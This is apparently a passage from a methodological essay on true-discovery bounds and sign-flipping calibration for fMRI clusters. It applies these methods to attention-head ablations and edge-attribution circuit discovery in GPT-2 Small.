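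A researcher can also first choose the minimum share of active voxels she wants in a cluster. *Adaptive Cluster Thresholding with Spatial Activation Guarantees Using All-resolutions Inference* (Chen, Goeman and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm that finds the largest clusters guaranteed to meet that minimum. The algorithm sets a separate cut-off for each cluster. If a minimum of 70% yields nothing useful, she can try 50% without weakening the guarantee. On two fMRI datasets, the search took less than a second.

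The bound applies to the number of voxels whose average difference is not zero in the processed images. Researchers usually smooth these images, which spreads signal between neighbouring voxels, so a voxel next to active tissue can count as active. Such a voxel is a true finding about the smoothed image, though perhaps not about the brain tissue at that spot.

### Calibrating the thresholds by sign-flipping

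Nearby voxels tend to be strongly and positively correlated, which usually keeps the Simes test valid but makes it too cautious. Andreella, Hemerik and colleagues (2020), in *Permutation-based true discovery proportions for fMRI cluster analysis*, recover some of the lost power by estimating from the data how the p-values behave together. Their method, pARI, works as follows when every subject has experienced both conditions:

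1. Make one map per subject, recording the difference between the two conditions at every voxel.
2. Toss a coin for each subject and, if it lands tails, reverse the sign of that subject's whole map.
3. Recompute the test at every voxel and sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
4. Repeat the coin tosses and the tests 999 times, and add the sorted p-values from the original maps to make 1,000 lists.
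5. Take a series of thresholds that a single number λ raises or lowers together, such as uλ/m for the u-th smallest of m p-values. Choose the largest λ at which at least 95% of the lists stay on or above the thresholds at every position.

The bound uses the same formula as before, with the condition h·pᵢ ≤ u·α replaced by pᵢ ≤ ℓᵤ, where ℓᵤ is the calibrated threshold for position u. Simes thresholds of the form uα/m correspond to λ = 0.05. If calibration raises λ to 0.20, every threshold becomes four times as large.

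Flipping the sign of a subject's whole map preserves the correlation between voxels. Suppose one subject's differences at three voxels are 0.4, 0.5 and −0.1. After a flip they are −0.4, −0.5 and 0.1, so the first two voxels still have the same sign and the third still has the opposite sign. If the researcher flipped each voxel separately, she would destroy this pattern and calibrate the thresholds for independent voxels, even though her voxels are correlated.

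The guarantee assumes that flipping signs leaves the joint distribution of the inactive voxels' differences unchanged. The real p-values of these voxels then behave like one more draw from the flipped ones. With probability at least 95%, the u-th smallest of them is at least ℓᵤ for every u at once, so fewer than u inactive voxels have p-values below ℓᵤ. In that case, if n voxels in a cluster have p-values below ℓᵤ, at least n − (u − 1) of them are active.

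Since T is unknown, the calibration has to use all the voxels. Including the active ones can only lower the sorted p-values, which makes λ smaller and the bounds more cautious. Andreella and colleagues describe an iterative version that reduces this effect. It uses the first bound to find how many voxels must be active, then recalibrates with that many left out, allowing for uncertainty about which ones they are. For 150,000 voxels, the basic version takes about four minutes and the iterative version about an hour.

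Sign-flipping requires that a subject's pattern of differences across the inactive voxels is as likely as the same pattern with every sign reversed. This is reasonable when each difference compares two conditions. If a voxel responds the same way to voices and to other sounds, swapping the two labels changes only the sign of the difference. The differences don't have to follow a normal distribution, and some subjects can have much noisier maps than others. To compare two groups of people, researchers shuffle the group labels instead, which requires the maps to be exchangeable between the groups when there is no effect.

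The method also requires at least six subjects. Five subjects allow 32 patterns of signs, but opposite patterns give identical two-sided p-values, so only 16 are distinct. With so few, the original maps can never be significant at the 5% level.

Andreella and colleagues checked the error rate on scans of 103 people at rest, where no experimental effect could exist. They drew two random groups of 20 people, compared them as if they had done different tasks, and repeated this 100 times for each of six imaginary experimental designs. They compared two groups because earlier work had found asymmetric errors in these scans, which can invalidate sign-flipping. In most of the designs, the uncalibrated Simes method never produced a false finding, which suggests that its real confidence level was well above 95%. The calibrated method produced some, at rates compatible with 5%. With only 100 repetitions,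 any rate from about 1% to 9% is compatible with 5%, so the check could have missed a modest excess.

### How much power calibration adds

The study of 140 listeners allows a comparison of three methods. Vesely, Finos and Goeman (2021), in *Permutation-Based True Discovery Guarantee by Sum Tests*, analysed the same clusters with a different local test. They set any voxel's test statistic below 3.2 to 0, added up the statistics in each group, and used sign-flipping to find how large the total could be by chance. The table gives the guaranteed share of active voxels at 95% confidence.

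| Cluster | Voxels | Simes | Calibrated Simes | Sum test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest, cut-off 3.2 | 40,094 | 85% | 97% | 98% |
| Left occipital part of it, cut-off 4 | 8,983 | 98% | 99% | 95% |
| Left parietal part of it, cut-off 4 | 859 | 76% | 91% | 50% |
| Right frontal part of it, cut-off 4 | 122 | 20% | 47% | 0% |
| Separate cluster near the right insula, cut-off 3.2 | 408 | 24% | 37% | 0% |

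Calibration raised all five bounds. In the largest cluster it guaranteed about 4,700 more active voxels than the Simes method, and in the smallest it raised the bound from 24 voxels to 57. In the 187-voxel cluster where the Simes bound was 0, it guaranteed 13 active voxels.

The sum test gave the best result for the largest cluster and the worst for the other four. Like Fisher's method, which also adds up scores, it suits widespread effects better than a few strong ones. Vesely and colleagues ran an analysis with 200 sign-flips in under eight minutes. Using 1,000 sign-flips took nine hours or more and did not raise the bounds.

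The gain can be much larger when there are few subjects. In a second study, 13 people judged whether pairs of words rhymed. Simes tests guaranteed that at least 38% of the voxels in a cluster of 34,115 were active, and pARI raised this bound to 89%. But part of the increase came from a setting called the shift (δ), which changes the thresholds to (u − δ)λ/(m − δ). The first δ thresholds are then zero or less, so any set of δ voxels or fewer gets a bound of 0, but λ can usually be larger, which can raise the bounds for large clusters. Andreella and colleagues chose δ = 27, the number of voxels in a 3 × 3 × 3 cube, because all the clusters they had found were large. That choice depended on the results, so the guarantee does not strictly cover the 89%. The bound was 67% with no shift, and the rise from 38% to 67% is a fairer measure of what calibration added. The shift hardly mattered in the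 study of 140 listeners, where the bound for the largest cluster was 96% without one.

In 2022, Blain, Thirion and Neuvial proposed Notip, a method that learns the shape of the threshold series from randomised data instead of fixing it in advance. They flip or permute the data many times, each time recording the smallest p-value, the second smallest, and so on up to the 1,000th, and use the quantiles at each rank as candidate thresholds. A second round of randomisation selects one candidate series, as in pARI. The proof requires the learning step to use a separate dataset. Reusing the dataset under study seems to cause no trouble in practice, but nobody has proved that it is safe.

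Andreella, Vesely and colleagues (2023), in *Selective inference for fMRI cluster-wise analysis, issues, and recommendations*, compared pARI and Notip on 36 pairs of conditions from a public archive. They looked for the largest cluster in which at least 80%, 90% or 95% of voxels were guaranteed to be active, and pARI with δ = 27 almost always found a larger one than Notip. Peyrouset, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), two of whom helped develop Notip, replied in *Cluster Size Matters*. They reproduced the result for large clusters and then raised the cut-off. The next table shows one region in their data as it shrinks, with sizes converted from cubic millimetres to voxels.

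| Cut-off | Voxels | Simes | Notip | pARI, δ = 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 956 | 30% | 66% | 75% |
| 3.5 | 355 | 46% | 82% | 82% |
| 4 | 138 | 79% | 90% | 78% |
| 4.5 | 26 | 88% | 92% | 0% |

At the lowest cut-off, both calibrated methods guarantee more than twice as many active voxels as Simes tests do. pARI loses this advantage as the region shrinks, and its bound for a region of 26 voxels has to be 0 because the shift is 27. Across 37 pairs of conditions, Peyrouset and colleagues found 481 clusters at a cut-off of 5. Simes tests and Notip guaranteed that every voxel in all 481 clusters was active, while pARI guaranteed this for only one cluster.

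Each team preferred the method it had helped to develop, but their measurements agree. The best method depends on the size of the sets a researcher expects to report. As with any local test, she has to choose the method before the analysis, and she has to choose the shift then too.

### Prompts as subjects, components as voxels

The same calibration could work on a language model, with prompts in place of subjects and components in place of voxels. Each prompt would produce one map, such as the effect of ablating each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small. Reversing the sign of a whole map would preserve any correlations between heads, so the researcher would no longer need the Simes test's assumption about dependence.

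The default shift of 27, chosen for brain scans, may be a poor choice for circuits because the bound for any circuit of 27 heads or fewer would be 0. Notip or an unshifted series of thresholds would suit small circuits better.

Symmetry is also less certain than in a scan. If a researcher compares each prompt with a corrupted version of itself, the argument about swapping labels works if the two versions are interchangeable when a head has no effect. Ablation has no such labels to swap. Removing a head might slightly improve the output on most prompts and badly damage it on a few, which would make the distribution of effects lopsided even if the average were zero. Averaging over many prompts reduces this problem, but the very small p-values that matter in a large search need the most prompts to become accurate.

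The coin tosses must also apply to independent units. Brain scans come from separate people, but researchers often generate prompts by putting different names into a few templates, so prompts that share a template may not be independent. If 1,000 prompts come from 15 templates, tossing one coin per template would be safer than tossing one per prompt, and would show how little independent evidence the experiment contains.

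Even with independent prompts, the result has a narrower scope than that of a brain study, where each subject has a different brain and a finding can therefore generalise to other people. All the prompts go through the same network, so a finding generalises to other prompts of the same kind but not to another network trained from a different starting point. To generalise across networks, the researcher would need to use at least six trained networks as subjects and know which components correspond across them.

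In another respect, researchers who study networks are better off, because they can ablate each component and test a null hypothesis about its effect on the output. Brain scans only measure activity. A voxel may be active when someone hears a voice without contributing to voice recognition, and no bound on the number of active voxels can show whether it contributes.

New data are also much cheaper in interpretability than in brain imaging. The median study in the survey scanned 33 people, and a laboratory may not be able to afford to scan another 33 to test a region chosen from the first group. Running a model on another thousand prompts may cost almost nothing, which strengthens the case for testing a finished circuit on new data. The bound is more useful when the researcher expects to keep revising the circuit or when relevant examples are scarce.

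*Simultaneous confidence regions for image excursion sets* points out that much of the brain may respond slightly to any task, so larger samples lead researchers to reject the hypothesis of zero change in more places. The same is likely to happen in a network, where few components have an effect of exactly zero. Prompts are easy to collect, and with enough of them the bound for all 144 heads could approach 144, which would be correct but would not help anyone find a circuit. The researcher can avoid this by stating in advance the smallest effect she would consider meaningful. She then subtracts it from every map before flipping the signs and uses one-sided tests, so that a true finding is a head whose average effect exceeds that minimum.

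## Attention heads in GPT-2 Small: a bound worked through

The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small are a good place to try true-finding bounds on a language model because there are few candidates, ablating all of them takes minutes on an ordinary computer, and researchers know one of the model's circuits unusually well.

### The circuit for indirect objects

Completing the sentence about Mary and John is an example of indirect object identification. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, generated such sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. A model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and then converts these scores into probabilities. The researchers measured the model's performance by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name ("Mary") minus the logit of the wrong one ("John"). It averaged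 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

Wang and colleagues traced the computation backwards from the output and arrived at a circuit of 26 heads, which they sorted into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | Detect that "John" has appeared before |
| Previous token | 2 | Pass information about "John" to the token after it |
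| Induction | 4 | Use that information to detect the repetition in a second way |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over when the name movers are missing |

The model kept 87% of its logit difference when every head outside the circuit was ablated. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) consider this circuit the closest thing to a known right answer in a realistic language model, and researchers often use it to grade automatic methods.

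Wang and colleagues used their judgement, without significance tests, to pick heads with large effects and suggestive attention patterns. They describe their choice of the eight backup heads as arbitrary. A researcher repeating the search today could choose heads just as freely and then compute a bound for the heads she chose.

### From ablations to p-values

She first has to decide how to ablate a head. Setting its output to zero gave Wang and colleagues noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on the head's average output. They instead replaced the output with its average over reference sentences that used the same template but three unrelated names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Anna gave a drink to". The head then still supplies information about the sentence's grammar, but not about which name occurred twice.

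For prompt i and head j, the effect is

Yᵢⱼ = (logit difference of the intact model) − (logit difference with head j ablated).

*ObserverBench* (2026) uses the same definition for single heads and for groups. An effect of 1 means that the ablation reduced the right name's lead by one logit on that prompt. With 1,000 prompts, the researcher runs the model 145,000 times and gets a table with 1,000 rows and 144 columns. Each null hypothesis concerns the mean of one column over all the prompts she could have drawn.

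The prompt distribution is part of the hypothesis. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned Mary a second time, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model gave the wrong name a higher logit 23% of the time. A head's mean effect could be quite different on such prompts, and a bound for the original templates does not cover them.

The number of candidates also depends on where the researcher ablates. Wang and colleagues counted a head at each token position as a separate component. By that count, their circuit made up 1.1% of the total, which implies about 2,400 candidates. If she instead ablates each head at every position at once, there are 144 candidates.

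### A minimum effect instead of zero

As with brain scans, a mean effect of exactly zero is a poor null hypothesis because it is almost always false. For language models there is a mathematical reason. Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that the computation downstream of a head is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. A real-analytic function can't be zero throughout a region unless it is zero everywhere, so if a head has any influence on the output, a mean effect of exactly zero would be a remarkable coincidence.

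Suppose a head has a mean effect of 0.01 logits, or 0.3% of the model's logit difference, and its effects vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.3. A test on 1,000 prompts would typically give a one-sided p-value of about 0.15. With 10,000 prompts the p-value would be 0.0004, and with 100,000 it would be so small that the number of heads the researcher tested wouldn't matter.

The researcher's null hypothesis should therefore be that a head's mean effect is at most δ, the smallest effect worth reporting. She computes

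t = (average effect − δ) / (standard deviation / √n)

for each head over n prompts, and takes a one-sided p-value. The table does this for an invented head with an average effect of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 1.2 over 400 prompts.

| δ in logits | Share of 3.56 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.0000004 |
| 0.036 | 1% | 0.000007 |
| 0.071 | 2% | 0.00008 |
| 0.178 | 5% | 0.02 |
| 0.356 | 10% | 0.82 |

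Wang and colleagues used cut-offs of 1% and 2% at different points in their analysis. Either would be a defensible δ, but the choice changes which heads count as true findings. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured effects on 1,000 prompt pairs and found 0.294 for the name mover L9H9 (head 9 in layer 9, counting from 0) and 0.05 for the backup head L10H2. If these estimates are accurate, both heads are true findings at 1%, only L9H9 is at 2%, and neither is at 10%, even though L9H9 is one of the three heads that copy the answer.

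The type of intervention can matter even more than δ. The effect of 0.294 comes from giving L9H9 the activation it has on a sentence with three unrelated names. Vaidvanathan and colleagues also did the reverse, running the model on the sentence with unrelated names and restoring only L9H9's original activation. This raised the logit difference by 2.575. The two experiments' rankings of all the heads had a correlation of only 0.51. A head can be a true finding under one intervention but not the other, so a paper that reports a bound should state which intervention it used.

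A one-sided test also misses heads that hurt performance. Ablating the two negative name movers raises the logit difference by 1.25 and 0.83, so the hypothesis that their effect is at most δ is true for any δ ≥ 0. To count harmful heads too, the researcher can test both directions and double the smaller p-value. This still misses a head that helps on half the prompts and hurts equally on the other half, because its mean effect is zero.

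Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, avoid that cancellation by averaging the absolute change in the model's score. To avoid choosing δ by hand, they add random paths to a circuit, measure how much removing one of the added edges matters, and use the results as the standard for the circuit's own edges. By this standard, Wang and colleagues' circuit contains unnecessary edges, and removing about 20% of its edges had little effect on how well it matched the model.

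Their null hypothesis is that an edge matters, so rejecting it identifies an edge the circuit can do without. A large p-value does not show that the circuit needs the edge, because the experiment may have been too small. A lower bound on true findings needs the opposite null hypothesis, that a head is unimportant.

### Twenty-six heads, at least 22 true findings

Suppose the researcher sets δ to 2% and α to 0.05. In this invented example, 12 strong heads have p-values of 0.0001, 14 weaker heads have p-values of 0.002, and the other 118 have p-values above 0.05. She reports the first two groups, 26 heads in total.

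To find h, the size of the largest group that the Simes test does not reject, she starts with the 118 heads with p-values above 0.05 and adds weaker heads one at a time. With k weaker heads, the group has 118 + k members, and the test rejects it if 0.002 is at most k × 0.05/(118 + k). For k = 4 this threshold is 0.0016, so the test does not reject the group. For k = 5 it is 0.00203, so it does. Therefore h = 118 + 4 = 122, and the model contains at least 144 − 122 = 22 heads with a mean effect above δ.

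The bound for a chosen set counts the heads that qualify by meeting the condition h·p ≤ u·α. A strong head has h·p = 0.0122 and qualifies at u = 1. A weaker head has h·p = 0.244 and first qualifies at u = 5, where u·α is 0.25. At u = 5 the formula subtracts 4 from the number of qualifying heads, which gives 26 − 4 = 22 for the whole reported set and 14 − 4 = 10 for the weaker heads. For a set of four weaker heads, u can be at most 4, so none of them qualifies and the bound is 0.

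| Chosen set | Simes tests | Holm's method |
|---|---|---|
| All 26 reported heads | 22 | 12 |
| The 12 strong heads | 12 | 12 |
| The 14 weaker heads | 10 | 0 |
| Any five of the weaker heads | 1 | 0 |
| Any four of the weaker heads | 0 | 0 |

The researcher can therefore say that at least ten of the 14 weaker heads matter, but not which ones. If the 14 seem to share a role, this may be all she needs. If she wants to write about four of them because their attention patterns make a good story, the bound doesn't support claims about those four, and she should test them on new prompts.

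The result for the strong heads holds under almost any assumptions, but the bound of 10 for the weaker heads requires the Simes test to be valid, which depends on how the measurements vary together. Holm's method makes no assumption about dependence. Its first threshold is 0.05/144, or about 0.00035, and it identifies all 12 strong heads. The threshold then rises to 0.05/132, or about 0.00038, which is still far below 0.002, so the bound for the weaker heads drops from 10 to 0. Hommel's correction, which also allows any dependence, does slightly worse here, guaranteeing 11 of the 12 strong heads without identifying any individually.

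She may also want to choose δ after seeing the results. The bounds above hold with 95% confidence only for one δ fixed in advance, but if she replaces h with 144 in the formula, they hold for every set and every δ at once. In the example, this lowers the bounds only slightly, from 22 to 21 for all 26 heads and from 10 to 9 for the weaker heads.

To see why this works, suppose each head is tested with δ set to its own true mean effect, so that all 144 null hypotheses are true. If the Simes test is valid for these p-values, there is a 95% chance that, for every u, fewer than u of them are at or below u × 0.05/144. At any δ she picks, a false finding is a head whose true mean is no higher than δ. Raising δ never lowers a p-value, so that head's p-value is at least as large as it was at its true mean. With the same 95% chance, then, fewer than u false findings have p-values at or below u × 0.05/144,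 for every u and whichever δ she picks.

### Whether the p-values can be trusted

All these bounds assume that each p-value is correct for its own head, and several ordinary features of ablation experiments can make it wrong.

The right standard error depends on whether the researcher's claim is limited to the 15 templates. If she draws 1,000 prompts at random from the templates and makes a claim only about sentences from them, the prompts are independent draws and the usual standard error is right. For a claim about sentences of this kind in general, she has only 15 independent examples of sentence structure. If the effects on two prompts from the same template have a correlation of 0.1, the standard error for the broader claim is about 2.8 times the usual one, and a p-value of 0.0001 becomes 0.09. The remedy, as with sign-flipping, is to treat each template as one observation.

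Small p-values also have to be calculated accurately. A t-test assumes that averages are roughly normal, and this approximation is least reliable far out in the tails, where the thresholds for 144 heads lie. A sign-flipping test assumes symmetry instead, but the number of sign patterns limits how small its p-values can be. With 1,000 patterns the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, so no head could pass Holm's method. Reaching the first threshold, 0.05/144, takes at least 2,880 patterns.

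Asiaee, who also certifies claims about this circuit sequentially, uses intervals that require scores between 0 and 1 but not normality or symmetry. For a head whose average score exceeds δ by 0.05, a one-sided version of these intervals would need about 1,600 prompts to reach significance at the 0.05/144 level, while a t-test would need fewer than 200 if the standard deviation were 0.2. Asiaee clips patching scores to keep them between 0 and 1, which turns negative scores into 0. A head whose unclipped scores average zero can therefore have a clearly positive mean after clipping, so δ has to allow for that.

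More basic errors can come from the code. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited an existing program for ablating heads in GPT-2 Small. Each layer of the model joins the outputs of its 12 heads into one list of numbers and multiplies the list by a matrix, which mixes the outputs. The program set a head-sized slice of the result to zero, so it removed part of every head's output in that layer instead of all of one head's.

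Huang compared this with a corrected version on a task where the model had to continue a repeated sequence of four words. The correlation between the two sets of 144 effects was 0.057, and the two versions' lists of the five most important heads had none in common. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model, the correlation was 0.001. Statistical tests can't detect an error like this. A closed test on the faulty output could have given a valid bound on the number of important slices, but not on the number of important heads.

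Measuring outcomes by accuracy can also hide effects. GPT-2 Small answered 99.5% of Huang's copying problems correctly and none of his arithmetic control problems. Because arithmetic accuracy was already 0%, no ablation could lower it. When accuracy is near 100%, an ablation can make the model much less confident without changing its answer. The log-probability of the right answer still varied in both tasks. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), ablating the S-inhibition heads in OLMoE 1B-7B cut the logit difference on indirect object identification from 3.95 to 0.95 but left accuracy unchanged.

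Huang then tested whether the top heads had larger effects than randomly chosen ones. He chose five heads using 100 copying problems and tested them on 100 others. Ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random sets of five heads and 0.051 for random sets from the same layers. None of the 1,000 random sets in either comparison had as large an average effect as the chosen five, giving a p-value of 0.001, the smallest possible with 1,000 draws.

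The evidence that these heads were specific to copying was much weaker. Their average effect on copying exceeded their effect on arithmetic by 0.139, with a p-value of 0.078 against random heads. When Huang reran the experiment with 500 problems per task, the difference shrank to 0.056 and the p-value rose to 0.274. In DistilGPT2 the same comparison gave 0.001. So the five heads in GPT-2 Small reliably matter for copying, but may matter about as much for other tasks.

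Huang's comparison with matched controls measures the average effect of five heads. One head with an effect of 2.06 could produce the average of 0.412 even if the other four did nothing. A closed test of the five heads on the held-out problems would give a lower bound on how many have an effect above δ, and the correction would be mild because there are only five candidates. The controls are useful for choosing δ because they show how much damage ablating an ordinary head does.

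### Shared prompts and interacting heads

Heads in a network are "not independent" in two senses, and only one of them is a statistical problem.

In the statistical sense, heads can be dependent because the researcher tests them all on the same prompts, so an unusual sample can push many estimates up or down together. Two unrelated heads may both have larger effects on prompts with rare names, and a sample with too many rare names will exaggerate both effects. The correlation can also be negative. If two name movers contribute to the same output, one may contribute more on the prompts where the other contributes less. A network probably has both kinds of correlation. The Simes test has no proven guarantee in that case, but flipping the signs of all heads' effects on a prompt together, as in the calibration for brain scans, preserves both kinds.

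The causal sense concerns what happens inside the model when a head is missing. If two heads supply the same name to a later component that needs only one copy, ablating either head alone does nothing, but ablating both ruins the answer. Both single-head null hypotheses are then true, so the bound for the pair should be 0, however many prompts or sign-flips the researcher uses. That bound is correct for the effect of ablating each head alone, but she may misread it as showing that the model doesn't use these heads.

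Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, point out that common tests of explanations assume that the effect of removing one component doesn't depend on the state of the others, and that this often fails in neural networks. The best-known case is the circuit of Wang and colleagues, who knocked out all three name movers and were surprised that the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over, which researchers call self-repair. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, found that the logit difference fell by 0.28 from 2.57 on their own prompts. When they also removed the eight backup heads, the combined effect was 1.9 times the sum of the individual effects.

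According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), the two negative name movers account for 39% of the self-repair in this task. They normally suppress the name that the name movers have copied, so when that copying stops, they suppress it less.

Wang and colleagues guessed that self-repair results from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found self-repair in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that many later heads in Pythia-1B are repaired too, though imperfectly. Measuring one head at a time therefore probably understates effects in many models, and bounds based on these measurements will tend to undercount the heads a model uses.

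Closed testing doesn't solve this problem, even though it tests groups of heads, because the intersection hypothesis for two heads is only that neither has an effect when ablated alone. If the researcher used joint ablation as her local test, she would almost always reject this hypothesis for the redundant pair described above, even though it is true. The test would then exceed its 5% error rate, and the bound would no longer be valid.

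If the researcher suspects that certain classes of heads work together, she can test their joint effects by listing each class as a candidate before the experiment. The null hypothesis for each class is that ablating all its heads together lowers the logit difference by at most δ. She could also add every pair of heads, but there are 10,296 pairs, so the thresholds would have to be much stricter.

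Another option is to remove the name movers first and then measure how much further damage removing each of the other 141 heads causes. Gong and colleagues rank heads by how much their effect grows after the first removal. They prove that measuring single heads in the intact model can give identical results for a completely dormant backup and an irrelevant head. In their experiments, a randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% when they ranked heads by ordinary single ablations. The figure was 40% when, instead of the name movers, they first removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the ranking depends on which heads are removed and not just on how much damage that does.

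Vaidvanathan and colleagues show how much knocking out the name movers can change a bound. The knockout raises the effect of L10H2 from 0.05 to 0.31, which takes it from below a 2% minimum to well above it. L11H2 goes from hurting performance by 0.36 to helping by 0.24. But for three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers, the effect changes by at most 0.02. Wang and colleagues selected the eight backup heads by their direct effect on the output after the knockout, without comparing it with their effect before, so some of them may not be backups in the sense of becoming more important.

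Changing a head can't alter the activity of earlier layers, which provides a check on claims about compensation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) applies this check by swapping the outputs of two name movers in layer 9 between paired prompts, at seven strengths. It measures the response of ten heads in layers 10 and 11, which the swap can affect, and of ten heads in layer 8 or earlier, where any apparent response would be an artefact.

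Because heads interact, the number of true findings also does not measure how much a set of heads contributes to the task. If three heads form a chain in which each needs the one before, ablating any of them breaks the chain, so all three count. If two heads back each other up perfectly, neither counts, because ablating one alone has no effect. Ablating more heads can even do less damage. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that ablating the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit help the model when the circuit is present but push it towards the wrong name once the circuit is ablated.

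A test of backup heads is valid only if the researcher decides which heads to remove before she looks at the results. The name movers are a safe choice on new prompts, because Wang and colleagues published them in 2022. If she picks three heads to remove after exploring her own data, her list of candidates has to include every set of three she might have removed, each paired with each of the 141 remaining heads, which makes about 69 million candidates. It is much easier to explore on one set of prompts, fix the three heads, and test the other 141 on a fresh set.

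## Automatically discovered circuits: single edges and the circuit as a whole

Ablating all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 Small takes minutes, but intervening on each of its 32,491 edges for many prompts takes millions of runs of the model. Researchers therefore often use an algorithm to estimate each edge's importance and build a circuit from the highest-scoring edges. P-values based on these estimates may not describe the effects of actual interventions. Researchers also usually want to make a claim about the whole circuit, and a bound on the number of true findings among its edges doesn't establish such a claim.

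### Scoring edges and cutting out a circuit

The algorithms work on pairs of clean and corrupted prompts. To measure an edge's effect by real patching, the researcher runs the model on the clean prompt but replaces only that edge's activation with its activation from the corrupted prompt. The effect is the resulting change in the logit difference. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) estimate in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that this takes two runs per edge and prompt, or about 6.5 million runs for 100 prompts in GPT-2 Small.

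Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces these runs with a gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when an edge's activation changes slightly. EAP multiplies the gradient by the difference between the edge's clean and corrupted activations, which assumes that the rate is constant between them. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every edge.

The rate is rarely constant, so a variant called EAP-IG (for "integrated gradients") averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. This helps, but the average can still be wrong. For example, suppose t runs from 0 at the corrupted input to 1 at the clean one. Edge A has activation t³ and adds the square of its activation to the output. Edge B has activation t and adds 0.7 times its activation.

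| Method | Edge A | Edge B |
|---|---|---|
| Real patching (size of effect) | 1 | 0.7 |
| EAP, gradient at the corrupted input | 0 | 0.7 |
| EAP, gradient at the clean input | 2 | 0.7 |
| EAP-IG | 0.5 | 0.7 |

EAP-IG ranks B above A, although A matters more. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) proves that integrated gradients can rank edges in the wrong order even when the edges' contributions add up. The paper's method, CEAP, weights each gradient by how far the activation moves at that step, which gives the correct values here, 1 for A and 0.7 for B.

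To get a circuit, the researcher averages each edge's scores over the prompts, ranks the edges by absolute value, keeps as many of the top edges as she wants, and discards any that no longer connect to the rest. One ranking therefore gives circuits of every size. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, cuts each ranking at ten sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the edges.

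An older algorithm, ACDC, uses real patching. As *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes it, ACDC starts from the full model and removes an edge whenever the task metric stays within a set tolerance of its original value.

### How much the scores and circuits vary

Méloux and colleagues measured how stable EAP scores are. For GPT-2 Small, they could also compute exact effects by real patching and compare them with the EAP scores. Across prompts, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect was often close to half its mean, while the standard deviation of its EAP score was often larger than the mean. Some of the variation therefore arises because the model uses an edge more on some prompts than on others, and the approximation adds more.

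They then resampled the prompts with replacement to make 100 data sets and ran EAP-IG on each. They did this for indirect object identification, for subject–verb agreement, and for a "greater-than" task in which the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. The table gives the average overlap between pairs of the resulting circuits, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The dash marks a combination with no reported figure.

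| Task | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Greater-than | – | 0.42 | 0.33 |

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an average overlap of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Only one combination reaches it, and its circuit under the default settings consisted of a single edge. The overall average is 0.56, or 0.50 without that combination.

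Some of the instability may come from circuits that never worked well. The Llama circuits for indirect objects disagreed with the full model's answer on about two thirds of the prompts. The Instruct model's circuits also had only 3 to 12 edges across various settings, and in circuits that small, a single edge can change the overlap considerably, since two seven-edge circuits that share six edges have an overlap of only 0.75.

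Overlap was higher when the team drew new data sets (0.79) or paraphrased the prompts (0.80). This is odd, because resampling should produce about as much variation as drawing new samples of the same size. The error of the Llama-3.2-1B circuit for indirect objects also fell from 66% to 15% with new data sets, so the data probably differed in other ways too, which makes the averages hard to compare.

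However, the circuits are far from random. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any of the 330 greater-than circuits that the team found in GPT-2 Small with varying settings, and seven edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

### What unstable scores do to p-values

A p-value remains valid when an edge's effect varies widely between prompts, because the null hypothesis is about the mean effect and the standard error accounts for the variation. With 100 prompts, an edge's mean lies 20 standard errors above zero if the standard deviation is half the mean, and 6.7 if it is 1.5 times the mean. Both edges would pass a Bonferroni correction for 32,491 candidates, which requires about 4.7 standard errors. If the researcher sets the minimum effect at half the edge's mean, the distances shrink to 10 and 3.3, and the second edge no longer passes. Variation between prompts therefore reduces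 power, but more prompts can restore it.

More prompts can't correct a biased approximation. Consider an edge with no real effect whose EAP score averages 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.2. That average is 2.5 standard errors above zero with 100 prompts and 7.9 with 1,000, so collecting more data makes the wrong conclusion look more certain. A true-finding bound based on EAP scores could be valid, but it would count edges with a high average EAP score. To count edges that affect the output, the researcher has to test them by actually patching them.

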